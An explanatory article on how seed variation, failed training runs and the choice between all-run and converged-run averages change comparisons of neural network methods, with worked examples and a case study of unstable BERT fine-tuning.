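# How averaging over random seeds and removing non-converged runs changes neural network comparisons

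## Random seeds, averages and runs that fail to converge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training finds useful values for them. The training program starts with random weights. It then feeds in a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps thousands or millions of times. One complete training of a network is called a run. After a run, researchers score the network on test examples not used in training.

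Several of those steps involve chance. A program takes its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights and scores. The scores are usually close, but occasionally a run fails to learn the task, and papers call it a failed or non-converged run. Most papers train each method a few times and compare average scores. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) puts the usual number at three to ten runs. With so few scores, the choice of which runs to include can change the average considerably.

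### Where chance enters

The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, and the order is normally reshuffled on every pass through the data (an epoch). Many training recipes also use data augmentation, which randomly alters each example, for instance by cropping or mirroring a picture, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one part.

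The last source is the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel workers, and the partial sums can arrive in a different order each time. Because the machine rounds every intermediate result, a different order gives a very slightly different total. The seed does not control this order. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with every random choice in training held fixed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

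In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier, with about 90% accuracy, 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and freezing the others. The standard deviation of accuracy (a measure of spread, defined below) was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for the GPU library, although the library's effect on a single operation was about 0.003%. When all the sources varied at once, the standard deviation was 0.26. It would have been about 0.47 if their effects were independent and added up.

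Summers and Dinneen explain this by the instability of training itself. They changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent and trained again. After three epochs, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten points. They finished at 90.0% and 90.12%, with clearly different weights. Any disturbance, however small, seems enough to change the course of training, so the kind of disturbance hardly matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) add in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances have this effect mainly in an early "chaotic" phase, and that it fades quickly afterwards. Summers and Dinneen did find nearly the full spread between runs when they introduced randomness only after 50 epochs, but that randomness continued through all the remaining epochs, so it was a much larger disturbance than a single tiny change.

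Some older methods give almost the same score whatever the random seed. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained text classifiers from 100 seeds each, and logistic regression gave the same score to three decimals every time.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Take n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ. The mean x̄ is their sum divided by n. The standard deviation across seeds is

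s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ),

roughly the typical distance of one run from the mean. The standard error is s / √n, the uncertainty of the mean itself.

*VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a paper on a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, supplies a convenient example. On one benchmark, four seeds scored 0.700, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.800. The mean is 0.775. The distances from it are 0.075 once and 0.025 three times, and their squares sum to 0.0075. Four different figures could now follow the "±" sign:

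| What "±" stands for | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, dividing by n | √(0.0075 / 4) | 0.043 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 | √(0.0075 / 3) | 0.050 |
| Standard error | 0.050 / √4 | 0.025 |
| 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors | 1.96 × 0.025 | 0.049 |

The paper reports 0.775 ± 0.043. Dividing by n − 1 in a standard deviation corrects for the fact that the mean comes from the same few scores. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, says that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, does not apply this correction by default. The notes add that a sample small enough for the choice to matter needs more careful statistics anyway, and four runs is such a sample. The error bar extends to 0.818, higher than any of the four runs scored, because three scores are close together at the top and one is well below them.

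The standard deviation shows how far the next run's score is likely to fall from the average, and more runs only make that estimate steadier. To judge whether method A is better than method B on average, readers need the standard error, which shrinks as runs accumulate. If the standard deviation in the example stayed at 0.050, a hundred runs would reduce the standard error to 0.005.

A "±" in a table is ambiguous unless the paper defines it, because papers use it for different quantities. In *FACE* (2025) it is the standard deviation over five runs. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) draws bands of 1.96 standard errors over 20 runs, which is less than half of one standard deviation. A reader who mistook those bands for standard deviations would underestimate the variation between runs by more than half.

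Even without retraining, a model's score would change with a different sample of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives ±3.4 percentage points as the usual error bar from this sampling on a 1,000-item benchmark, and reports that the variation from retraining was about twice as large. The difference can be much greater. Yuan and Zobel measured the language model XLNet on a sentiment task using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Resampling the test items gave 0.54 ± 0.014, while retraining from 100 seeds gave 0.67 ± 0.209.

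Since 2024, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) traces how the rule grew. The rule is part of a checklist that NeurIPS still requires with every paper (NeurIPS, 2026). Some authors now state which measure they use under the table, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does.

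### Why one run is not enough

The best-known demonstration comes from named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations in text. In 2016, Ma and Hovy reported an F1 score of 91.21% for their system, and Lample and colleagues reported 90.94% for theirs. Ma and Hovy concluded that their system was a significant improvement. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran both groups' code many times, changing only the seed.

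| System | Published | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The order flips, with the system that had looked weaker now having a median (middle) score 0.17 points higher and less variation in its scores. With this many runs, the standard error of each mean is about 0.03 points, so the new order is fairly secure. But 0.17 is smaller than either standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves around those medians, a researcher who trained each system once would see the wrong system score higher a little over one time in four.

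None of the 86 reruns reached the published score of 91.21, which may have come from a lucky seed or from some difference in set-up that the released code does not reproduce. The result also concerns two complete systems, which differ mainly in how they process the letters of a word. When Reimers and Gurevych varied only this part, it made no significant difference on this task.

A common remedy is to train several times and keep the run that does best on a separate development set. This worked badly for the Lample system, where the correlation between development and test rank was only 0.229. The run with the best development score got 90.31% on the test set, while the run with the second-best development score got 91.00%.

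*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces. Across three training seeds, the best variant was different for every seed on 9 of 34 metrics, and the same for every seed on only 9. The variants were closely related, which makes such changes in ranking more likely.

A single run can be enough when the gap between methods is large relative to the spread across seeds. Repeating runs is often impractical for large models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for its main results because its 3-billion-parameter experiments processed about 1.07 trillion tokens (word pieces). The most important configuration was trained with three seeds, and the method's average gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. However, its effect on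 a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have given either sign.

Yuan and Zobel cite published claims that one language model beats another by 0.008, 0.0132 or 0.0173, made without accounting for seeds. In their own experiments, the standard deviation of F1 exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases, and they therefore reject such claims. This is a reason to distrust the claims, but a standard deviation that large can come from variation across all runs or from a few runs that learned nothing, and these need different remedies.

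### Four kinds of bad run

Papers use "failed run" for at least four things.

A run can stay at chance, meaning that the loss barely falls and the finished network does no better than a guess that ignores the input. This can be hard to spot because the score of such a guess depends on the test. In Yuan and Zobel's fake-news task, a RoBERTa-type model had 67% accuracy, level with logistic regression. But its recall, averaged over the two classes, was exactly 0.50, with zero deviation across resamples of the test items, and its average precision was 0.34. A model that gives every item the same answer has these figures. It finds all the cases of the common class and none of the other, so its accuracy is the common class's share of the items, 67%, its average recall is (1 + 0)/2, and its average precision is half of 0.67.

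A run can diverge numerically, meaning that its loss falls normally for a while and then shoots up, sometimes permanently. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) trained a small language model from 188 seeds and saw 18 diverge within the first 5% of the planned training, which its authors think understates the true rate. Whether a spike counts as a divergence depends on the definition. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) requires the loss to stay more than 0.5 nats per token (a logarithmic unit of prediction error) above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Of four runs that differed only in seed, two met this definition, and a third spiked but recovered quickly and counted as stable. That study deliberately added noise to the training data; without it, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size.

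A run can learn the task and still score low. Reimers and Gurevych trained one configuration for finding entities in text from two seeds and got 82.5% and 74.3%, so both networks had clearly learned something. Statisticians use outlier tests to find scores like the lower one. A common test, which Coakley and Gundersen use, flags any score that falls below the lower quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. But an outlier run is not the same as a non-converged run. If four of eight runs score 90 and the other four are stuck at 50, the quartiles are 50 and 90, the limit is −10, and the test flags none of the stuck runs.

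A run can also crash for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a machine failure or an expired time limit. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, notes that the training log of OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, records at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, and distinguishes these from restarts after a diverged loss. A crash leaves no score to discard, but the restarted run is a new draw. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports a second run from seed 42, launched partly because of a session limit on the computing platform. That run diverged, with its loss jumping from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps, while the other run from the same seed did not. It also isn't always clear that a crash is unrelated to the method. Coakley and Gundersen could not complete two settings for one forecasting model because it ran out of GPU memory, and a model's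 memory requirement is one of its properties.

### The headline result

Most readers take away only a paper's headline result, which is the number or ranking in the abstract or the bold entry in the main table. Researchers choose how to summarise their runs to get that result, and the choice can change a ranking even when every run has worked. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator from 25 seeds and scored each trained model ten times, using new random numbers to generate the images each time. Ranking the 25 models by their average, best and worst scores gave three different orders.

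A single non-converged run can pull the mean far from the other runs, which makes it harder to choose what to report. Authors may report the all-run mean, which averages every run they started, or the converged-run mean, which averages only the runs left after applying an exclusion rule. They may also report the failure rate, the share of runs that did not converge.

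## How one failed run moves an average, and what removing it does

Suppose researchers train two methods from five random seeds each on a yes-or-no classification task, where guessing scores 50%. Method A scores 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. Method B scores 83, 84, 84, 85 and 50, the last from a run that never learned the task.

| | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
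| A, all runs | 5 | 80.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| B, all runs | 5 | 77.2 | 15.2 | 6.8 |
| B, converged runs only | 4 | 84.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A has the higher average over all runs, 80.0 to 77.2, but removing B's non-converged run raises B's average to 84.0, which puts it ahead of A. Every converged run of B beat every run of A, so the order depends entirely on whether one score out of ten is included.

With all five runs included, A leads by 2.8 points, which is less than half the combined standard error of the two means, √(0.7² + 6.8²) ≈ 6.8. Among converged runs, B leads by 4.0 points, almost five times the combined standard error for that comparison. Researchers who keep all five runs therefore learn very little about which method has the higher average, because the failed run causes nearly all the uncertainty.

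B's error bar, which extends one standard deviation either side of the all-run mean, runs from 62.0 to 92.4. The upper end is more than seven points above B's best run, but if B's scores followed a bell curve, about one run in six would score higher than that. The lower end is in a range where no run scored.

### The mean and variance of two groups of runs

B's runs fall into two groups, and the arithmetic is simple once the groups are separate. Let p be the failure rate, m the mean score of converged runs and f the score of a non-converged run. A share 1 − p of the runs averages m and a share p scores f, so

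all-run mean = (1 − p)m + pf = m − p(m − f).

For B this is 84 − 0.2 × 34 = 77.2. Each point of failure rate costs B about a third of a point.

For the variance (the square of the standard deviation), imagine first that every converged run scores exactly m, and write d for the gap m − f. The all-run mean is then pd below the converged runs and (1 − p)d above the non-converged ones. Weighting the squared distances by the share of runs at each gives

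(1 − p)(pd)² + p((1 − p)d)² = p(1 − p)d².

Real converged runs also differ a little among themselves, which adds (1 − p) times their variance to the total. If non-converged runs differ too, they add p times their variance. For B, the gap between the groups contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 34² = 185 and the variation among converged runs contributes 0.4. The square root of the total is 13.6, and correcting for having only five runs raises it to the 15.2 in the table. B's standard deviation therefore depends almost entirely on how far chance lies below 84 and how often runs end there.

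With B's converged runs left as they are, the long-run figures at other failure rates are these:

| Failure rate | All-run mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 83.7 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 82.3 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 77.2 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 67.0 | 17.0 |

The mean falls in proportion to the failure rate p, but when p is small the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of p, so rare failures affect the spread much more than the mean. One failure in a hundred runs lowers the mean by a third of a point but quadruples the standard deviation.

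### Trials from the 1990s

A mean and standard deviation describe scores well if the scores follow a bell curve, but Lawrence, Back and colleagues (1997) showed in *On the Distribution of Performance from Multiple Neural Network Trials* that neural network scores often do not. In one experiment, they trained five kinds of small network 100 times each to predict the next value of a chaotic time series and measured the error, so lower scores were better.

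Four of the five had connections with a built-in memory of earlier signals. There was a simpler design (FIR) and a more elaborate one (IIR), each trained with and without an extra adjustable multiplier on every connection. With the multipliers, the median error on test data was 0.069 for FIR and 0.008 for IIR, so a typical IIR run was about eight times as accurate. But the mean errors were almost the same, 0.073 for FIR and 0.074 for IIR, because a minority of very bad runs raised the IIR mean. FIR also had the smaller standard deviation, so someone who saw only the means and standard deviations would choose FIR. IIR was still the bigger risk for anyone who could train only once, since a quarter of its runs had an error of 0.144 or more, against 0.102 for FIR.

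The same data contain a case like B's 92.4, but in the opposite direction. For IIR with the multipliers, the mean error minus one standard deviation is −0.024, although this kind of error cannot be negative. Without the multipliers it is 0.118, which is lower than the error of the best of the 100 runs, 0.130.

The plainest of the five networks, by contrast, had scores close to a bell curve, and its mean error, 0.0019, was far below that of either network with multipliers. The distribution of scores also depended on the task. In another experiment, Lawrence and colleagues trained networks to imitate a randomly generated function and made that function steadily more complex. On the simplest version, most runs did well, with a tail of worse ones. On the most complex version, the scores formed three separate peaks and most runs were towards the bad end, so poor runs could not reasonably be set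 aside as exceptions.

### The failure rate at which the methods tie

If A always converges, B's all-run mean equals A's when 84 − 34p = 80, so p = 4/34, or about 12%. In general the break-even rate is

p* = (m_B − m_A) / (m_B − f),

A and B have the same all-run mean when B's failure rate equals its advantage over A in converged runs divided by the drop in B's score when a run fails to converge. Here that rate is 12%, and B has the higher all-run mean only below it.

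With five runs, B's lowest nonzero observed failure rate is 20%, so a single non-converged run puts A ahead in the comparison over all runs, whatever B's true failure rate. The same is true for any number of runs up to eight. With nine or more runs, B stays ahead despite one failure.

The break-even rate also depends on f, which often depends more on the test than on the method. If the task had ten equally common classes instead of two, a network that learned nothing would score 10, and B would tie with A at a failure rate of 4/74, about 5%. In the extreme case, a run's loss grows without limit and makes the all-run mean infinite, however many good runs there are. In *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, a review of studies that test statistical methods on artificial data, Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found a published table of average prediction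 errors with several infinite entries, presumably for this reason.

### How little a few seeds reveal about the failure rate

If runs fail independently with probability p, the chance that all n runs converge is (1 − p)ⁿ. A method that fails one time in five has no failed runs in about 33% of five-seed experiments (0.8⁵) and 51% of three-seed ones (0.8³). The chance first drops below 5% at 14 seeds.

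Suppose B's true failure rate is 20%, so its true all-run mean is 77.2 and A is better on that measure. Groups that each train B five times would report very different results.

| Non-converged runs of B | Share of experiments | B's all-run mean | Result against A (80.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 84.0 | B ahead by 4.0 |
| 1 | 41% | 77.2 | A ahead by 2.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 70.4 | A ahead by 9.6 |
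| 3 or more | 6% | 63.6 or less | A ahead by 16.4 or more |

A third of the groups would see no failed runs and would report that B wins, with a tiny standard deviation. They would have reported every run and removed none. At the break-even failure rate of 12%, 53% of five-seed experiments would show no failure.

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the observed results. In the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which a result at least as high would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as low would occur only 2.5% of the time. For five successes in five, the lower limit s solves s⁵ = 0.025, which gives 47.8%, and the interval runs from there to 100%. For four successes in five, it runs from 28.4% to 99.5%. *Metaprop*, which describes a program for pooling proportions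 from several studies, notes that these intervals are conservative, meaning somewhat wider than necessary. Even allowing for that, A's five out of five and B's four out of five are compatible with the same underlying rate. If both methods were equally likely to fail, a single failure among the ten runs would be one of B's half the time.

Pawel and colleagues advise authors to state explicitly when no failures occurred, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the method never failed or nobody checked. A report of no failures means little without the number of runs.

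Twenty seeds are better, but they don't settle whether the divergence rate is below B's break-even rate. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* found no divergence in 20 runs on clean data. A true rate of 14%, which is above break-even, would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) calculates how many runs the publisher of a fine-tuned model (a trained model given further training for a particular purpose) needs before calling the training recipe reliable. The publisher chooses the highest failure rate to tolerate, ε, and an acceptable risk, δ, of approving a recipe that exceeds it. If no run fails, N runs are enough when 1 − δ^(1/N) ≤ ε. This takes 22 runs when ε and δ are both 10%, 59 when both are 5%, and 459 when both are 1%. A good recipe can still fail this test by chance. At the 10% level, a recipe with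 a true failure rate of 5% needs 128 runs, a few of which may fail, for an 80% chance of passing. The paper also recommends fixing the number of runs before the first one, so that nobody can stop when the results happen to look good.

Most researchers have far fewer runs than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one configuration from three seeds. Two runs averaged about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which the paper attributes to an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. That is plausible, but with one failure in three runs, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate goes from under 1% to 91%. The estimated standard deviation, 4.4 points, has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, and even that assumes normally distributed scores. The repeat training was still worth doing, since it overturned five conclusions already written down. The paper estimates that confirming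 its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and an effect half as large about 40.

### Which average a reader needs

The all-run mean is the expected score of someone who trains the method once and has to use the result, while the converged-run mean is the expected score of someone who can recognise a non-converged run and start again. For B, the converged-run mean is 84, and getting a usable network takes 1/(1 − p) = 1.25 runs on average. On a yes-or-no task, a score of 50 on held-out data is easy to notice, and the extra quarter of a run matters little when a run takes minutes. When a run takes weeks on a large cluster, the failure rate may matter more than four points of accuracy.

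Neither average describes a typical run of B. The mean over all runs, 77.2, is almost six points from the nearest score B achieved. Someone who trains B once can expect an 80% chance of scoring about 84 and a 20% chance of an unusable model.

Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, recommend testing the fallback that a real user would adopt. Here that might mean training B once and switching to A if B gets stuck. The expected score is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 80 = 83.2, which is higher than the all-run mean of either method alone. The drawback, as Pawel and colleagues point out, is that this score measures a mixture of the two methods rather than B itself.

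Medical researchers have long argued about a similar choice, which arises when some patients in a clinical trial stop taking the treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients according to the treatment they were assigned, while a per-protocol analysis looks at the effect on those who followed the plan. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* treats these as different quantities to estimate, and adds that clinicians have important questions that neither analysis covers. It also warns that the usual way of getting the per-protocol figure, which drops patients whose results the trial recorded, is a known source of bias. The all-run mean corresponds to intention-to-treat. The converged-run mean is also a legitimate quantity, provided nobody presents it as the expected result of training B once.

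### When removal is not neutral

The effect of leaving out a run depends on why it is missing. Suppose a power cut had ended B's fifth run, which would otherwise probably have scored about 84 like the others. Leaving it out would not change B's expected mean, and statisticians call such data missing completely at random. But B's fifth run scored 50 because training got stuck, and the researcher leaves it out because of that score. Data left out because of their own values are missing not at random. Removing them raises B's expected mean by p(m − f), here 6.8 points, and does not change A's.

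Removal does not always change a ranking. If both methods fail at the same rate p and their non-converged runs end at the same score f, the gap between the all-run means is

(1 − p)(m_B − m_A).

If two methods fail equally often and their failed runs have the same average score, the gap between their averages over all runs is smaller than the gap between their converged runs but has the same sign. Removing failed runs can reverse the order of the methods only when they differ in how often they fail or in how their failed runs score. A comparison should detect these differences, but five seeds are usually too few to do so.

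Wünsch and colleagues object to treating failures as missing data. Missing data usually means values that exist but that nobody recorded. When a method fails, no such value exists, and in their words, "failure is the result we get!" The objection applies even more strongly to most non-converged neural networks, because they still produce scores. B's fifth run has a valid score, which is missing only if somebody deletes it. A run that hits a time limit is a partial exception, because it might have learned the task later.

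They illustrate the harm with two methods tested on many data sets. The first produces no result on 20% of the data sets, and the second never fails. Both are 85% accurate where the first works, but the second averages 72% over all the data sets because it is only about 20% accurate on the rest. Comparing 85% with 72% penalises the second method for attempting the hard data sets. A common fix is to drop those data sets for both methods. That makes less sense for seeds, because a seed that is bad for one network is not usually bad for a different one. Dropping A's fifth run to match B's would discard a good score of 82 and lower A's mean to 79.5 for no reason.

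Pawel and colleagues describe how the handling of non-convergence affected the evidence for a well-known rule in medical statistics, which asks for at least ten patients with the outcome for every variable in a logistic regression. The rule rests on a 1996 simulation study that has been cited more than 8,000 times. Later researchers found that the study's results depended on how it had handled the repetitions in which the regression did not converge, which were more common when there were few patients. Pawel and colleagues also reanalysed a comparison of seven methods for combining published studies. In one setting, the standard method always converged and raised a false alarm about 2% of the time. When they kept only the repetitions in which all seven methods had converged, its rate rose to about 7%, above the usual limit of 5%. Two of the other methods need statistically significant studies,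 so the repetitions that remained were more likely to produce false alarms.

Authors seldom explain how they handled failed runs. Of the 482 simulation studies that Pawel and colleagues reviewed, 23% mentioned such failures and 14% described how they handled them. The most common approach was to drop only the failing method's results, which is also the approach most likely to make that method look better than it is. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reports that many comparisons on real data also leave out this information.

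Replacing a bad run has the same effect as removing it and is harder to notice. A researcher who keeps starting new seeds until five of B's runs converge will start 6.25 runs on average and report a mean of about 84 over five runs, and the table won't show that any failed. Deciding how to count the runs after seeing the scores is also risky. *Presenting and Analyzing the Results of AI Experiments*, by Giles and Lawrence, warns that trying many settings can make a chance result look significant, and being free to choose between two averages adds one more setting to try.

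Lawrence and colleagues thought removing runs might be reasonable when a fairly small number converge badly, if the authors also report the percentage that failed. In the example, "84.0 over the four runs that converged, out of five" is a fair report if the fifth run's score of 50 is also given. A reader can then calculate the average over all five runs as (4 × 84 + 50) / 5 = 77.2.

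## Fine-tuning language models on small datasets

The ranking of methods A and B depended on one failed run, and something similar happened in published work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT on small datasets found that some runs learned nothing. For at least one method proposed as a fix, nearly all of the reported gain on one task came from having fewer failed runs. Most of the failures came from a flaw in the standard training procedure.

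The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights. In pretraining, it learns general language by filling in words hidden from a large body of English text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task. Researchers attach a new final layer with one output per class and train the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three epochs. Only the new layer starts from random values, and it holds 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the total. BERT's creators knew that fine-tuning could fail on small datasets, so they trained several times and kept the run with the best development score.

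### 2,100 runs and a criterion for failure

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the random seed affected results. They used four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST (whether a line from a film review is positive). For each of the first three tasks, they combined 25 random initialisations of the final layer with 25 orders of the training data, for 625 runs per task. For SST they used 15 of each. Only the task, initialisation and data order varied across the 2,100 runs.

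| Task | Training examples | Always guessing the commonest class | Standard deviation across seeds | Best earlier result with BERT | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 53 | 6.9 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 75 | 6.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 0 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 51 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

Scores are out of 100. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which ranges from −100 to 100 and is 0 for a model that ignores its input. On RTE, the best of 625 runs beat the earlier published results by about seven points with the same model and recipe, a gain that would have looked like a clear advance if it had come from a new method.

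Scores on the three small tasks varied partly because some runs ended close to the score for always guessing the most common class. On RTE and MRPC, the scores formed two separate peaks, one at that level. With the worst seeds, a run was more likely to end near that score than to beat it.

*On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) counts a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that of a classifier that always picks the most common class. The rule is simple, and researchers can set the threshold before training because it depends only on the data. However, the RTE development set has only 277 questions, so a model that guessed each answer at random would beat the 53% threshold about one time in six and count as converged. The rule also requires the score and the threshold to use the same measure. Dodge and colleagues score MRPC by the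 average of accuracy and F1, which is 75 for a model that always answers "same meaning". Mosbach and colleagues list 75 as the baseline next to F1 alone, but that model's F1 would be about 81, so it would count as converged if the threshold were read literally.

Some of the failures were predictable. Dodge and colleagues' initialisation 12 ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If initialisation made no difference, there would be about a 0.5% chance of any initialisation ranking in the top three on all four tasks. A laboratory that always uses the same few seeds may therefore get a misleading failure rate, even over many experiments.

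Bad runs were also recognizable early. On CoLA, a researcher could have stopped the diverged runs halfway through the first epoch. Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs, checking them partway and finishing only the most promising. For a computing budget equal to 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training and finish the other 11. This is also an exclusion rule, and a reasonable one for somebody who wants a single good model, but the best run's score is a poor guide to what one run of the recipe would achieve.

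### Why the runs failed

In 2020, the two popular explanations for unstable fine-tuning were small datasets and catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned in pretraining.

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause fine-tuning runs to fail by cutting three datasets to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuning from 25 seeds on each. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken. One run failed on CoLA and none failed on the other two datasets, about as many as with the full data. The number of training steps therefore mattered much more than the number of examples, and small datasets had seemed to cause failures because three epochs on them is very few steps.

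In the failed runs, forgetting occurred mainly in the upper layers. Restoring the pretrained weights of about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the model's ability to fill in hidden words. The failed runs lost this ability without learning the new task. Their training loss stayed almost constant at about 0.69, which is −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability.

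The loss could not fall because the lower layers had almost stopped changing. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes. In a failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers and close to zero in the lower ones, a problem called vanishing gradients. A successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly a hundred times larger than those of the failed run. This comparison uses one run of each kind, although the same pattern appeared in two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

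The main culprit was a missing line in the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. At every step it moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too low, and v takes much longer than m to recover. A √v that is too small makes the step too large. The original Adam algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the step at time t by

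√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

The original BERT code left out Adam's bias correction, and several widely used software libraries copied that version. Without the correction, the first step is 3.2 times too large and the twelfth is 6.6 times too large. Fine-tuning on RTE takes about 470 steps, and the learning rate (the overall size of the steps) rises gradually during the first tenth of them, a phase called warm-up. The steps are still 4.6 times too large when warm-up ends and 1.6 times too large when training ends. On a dataset that needs many thousands of steps, the error disappears early in training and does little harm.

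Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction and training for 20 epochs instead of three. Training for longer probably helps partly because it also stretches the warm-up, which keeps the learning rate low while the error is largest. They compared three recipes on the development sets:

| Recipe | RTE standard deviation | RTE mean | RTE best | CoLA standard deviation | CoLA mean | CoLA best |
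|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| Mixout | 7.9 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 20.9 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Repaired | 2.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

The original and repaired recipes were each run with 25 seeds. The Mixout mean and best scores are identical to those in the original Mixout paper, which came from 20 runs.

On RTE, the original recipe's mean accuracy is below the 53% that a constant guess would get, so most of its runs must have failed. Yet its standard deviation is smaller than Mixout's. The paper defines stability as a small standard deviation, so by that definition a recipe that nearly always fails is more stable than one that sometimes works. Mosbach and colleagues note this problem in some of their other settings, where every run ended below the baseline. The standard deviation should therefore be reported with the failure rate.

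### How much of Mixout's gain came from fewer failures

Mixout is a modified form of dropout that temporarily resets parts of the network to their pretrained values instead of switching them off, which keeps the network close to where it started. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, fine-tuned BERT from 20 seeds with each of several settings. On CoLA, the usual recipe averaged 38.8 and one version of Mixout averaged 57.4, but the best run scored 63.3 with the usual recipe and 62.1 with Mixout.

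The paper also reports that 7 of 20 runs failed with the usual recipe and 1 of 20 failed with Mixout. A failed run on CoLA scores about 0, so the converged runs averaged about 38.8 × 20/13 = 59.7 with the usual recipe and 57.4 × 20/19 = 60.4 with Mixout, a difference of only 0.7 points. The other 17.9 points, about 96% of the gain, came from fewer failed runs.

The same calculation works for the three CoLA recipes above, but the failure counts must be inferred from the means and standard deviations. If 6 of the 25 original runs scored 0, the other 19 averaged 60.0. The formula for two groups of runs then gives a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76) × 60 = 25.6, which matches the published figure. For Mixout, three failures in 20 runs fit best. The repaired recipe cannot have had any failures, because a single zero among 25 runs would raise its standard deviation from 1.8 to about 12.

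| CoLA recipe | Runs | Failed runs | All-run mean | Converged-run mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, Lee and colleagues | 20 | 7 | 38.8 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Mixout alone | 20 | 1 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| Original recipe, Mosbach and colleagues | 25 | 6 (inferred) | 45.6 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| Mixout with an added penalty | 20 | 3 (inferred) | 51.9 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| Repaired recipe | 25 | 0 (inferred) | 62.1 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

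The two groups ran almost the same baseline, differing mainly in how many examples they used per step. Their means differ by 6.8 points across all runs but by only 0.3 across converged runs, so most of the gap comes from how many runs failed to converge.

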